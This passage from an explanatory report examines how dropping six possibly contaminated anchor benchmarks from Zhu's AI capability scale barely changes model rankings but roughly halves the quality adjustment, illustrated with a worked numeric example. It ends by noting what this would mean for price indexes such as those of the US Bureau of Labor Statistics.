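Zhu's capability scale relies on ten anchor benchmarks that connect older and newer models. Six of them behaved differently for models released at different times, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998). But it lowered the estimated rate of price decline by 0.40 a year with one method of handling errors in capability and by 0.51 with another, and roughly halved the adjustment for capability with both.

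A small example shows how the ranking can stay the same while the adjustment changes so much. Suppose the models on sale in the first year have capabilities of 1 and 1.5, and those in the second year have 3 and 3.5. If each unit of capability adds 0.3 to the logarithm of the price, the average rise of 2 units gives an adjustment of 0.6. Suppose that removing the suspect benchmarks then moves the second year's models to 2 and 2.5. The four models stay in the same order, but the average rise is only 1 unit and the adjustment falls to 0.3. The adjustment changes only if the spacing changes unevenly. Halving every gap would leave it at 0.6, because each unit would then add twice as much to the logarithm of the price.

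The size of this effect is less certain than the two figures suggest. With the method Zhu chose in advance, which uses many plausible values for each model's capability, removing the benchmarks lowered the rate by only 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67. The fact that those benchmarks behave differently over time also doesn't prove that their questions leaked, since newer models may really have improved more on the skills they test.

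Economists have proposed using benchmark scores to adjust consumer software prices for quality. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't currently do this. If it did, its inflation estimate could be wrong even if the scale ranked the models almost perfectly.
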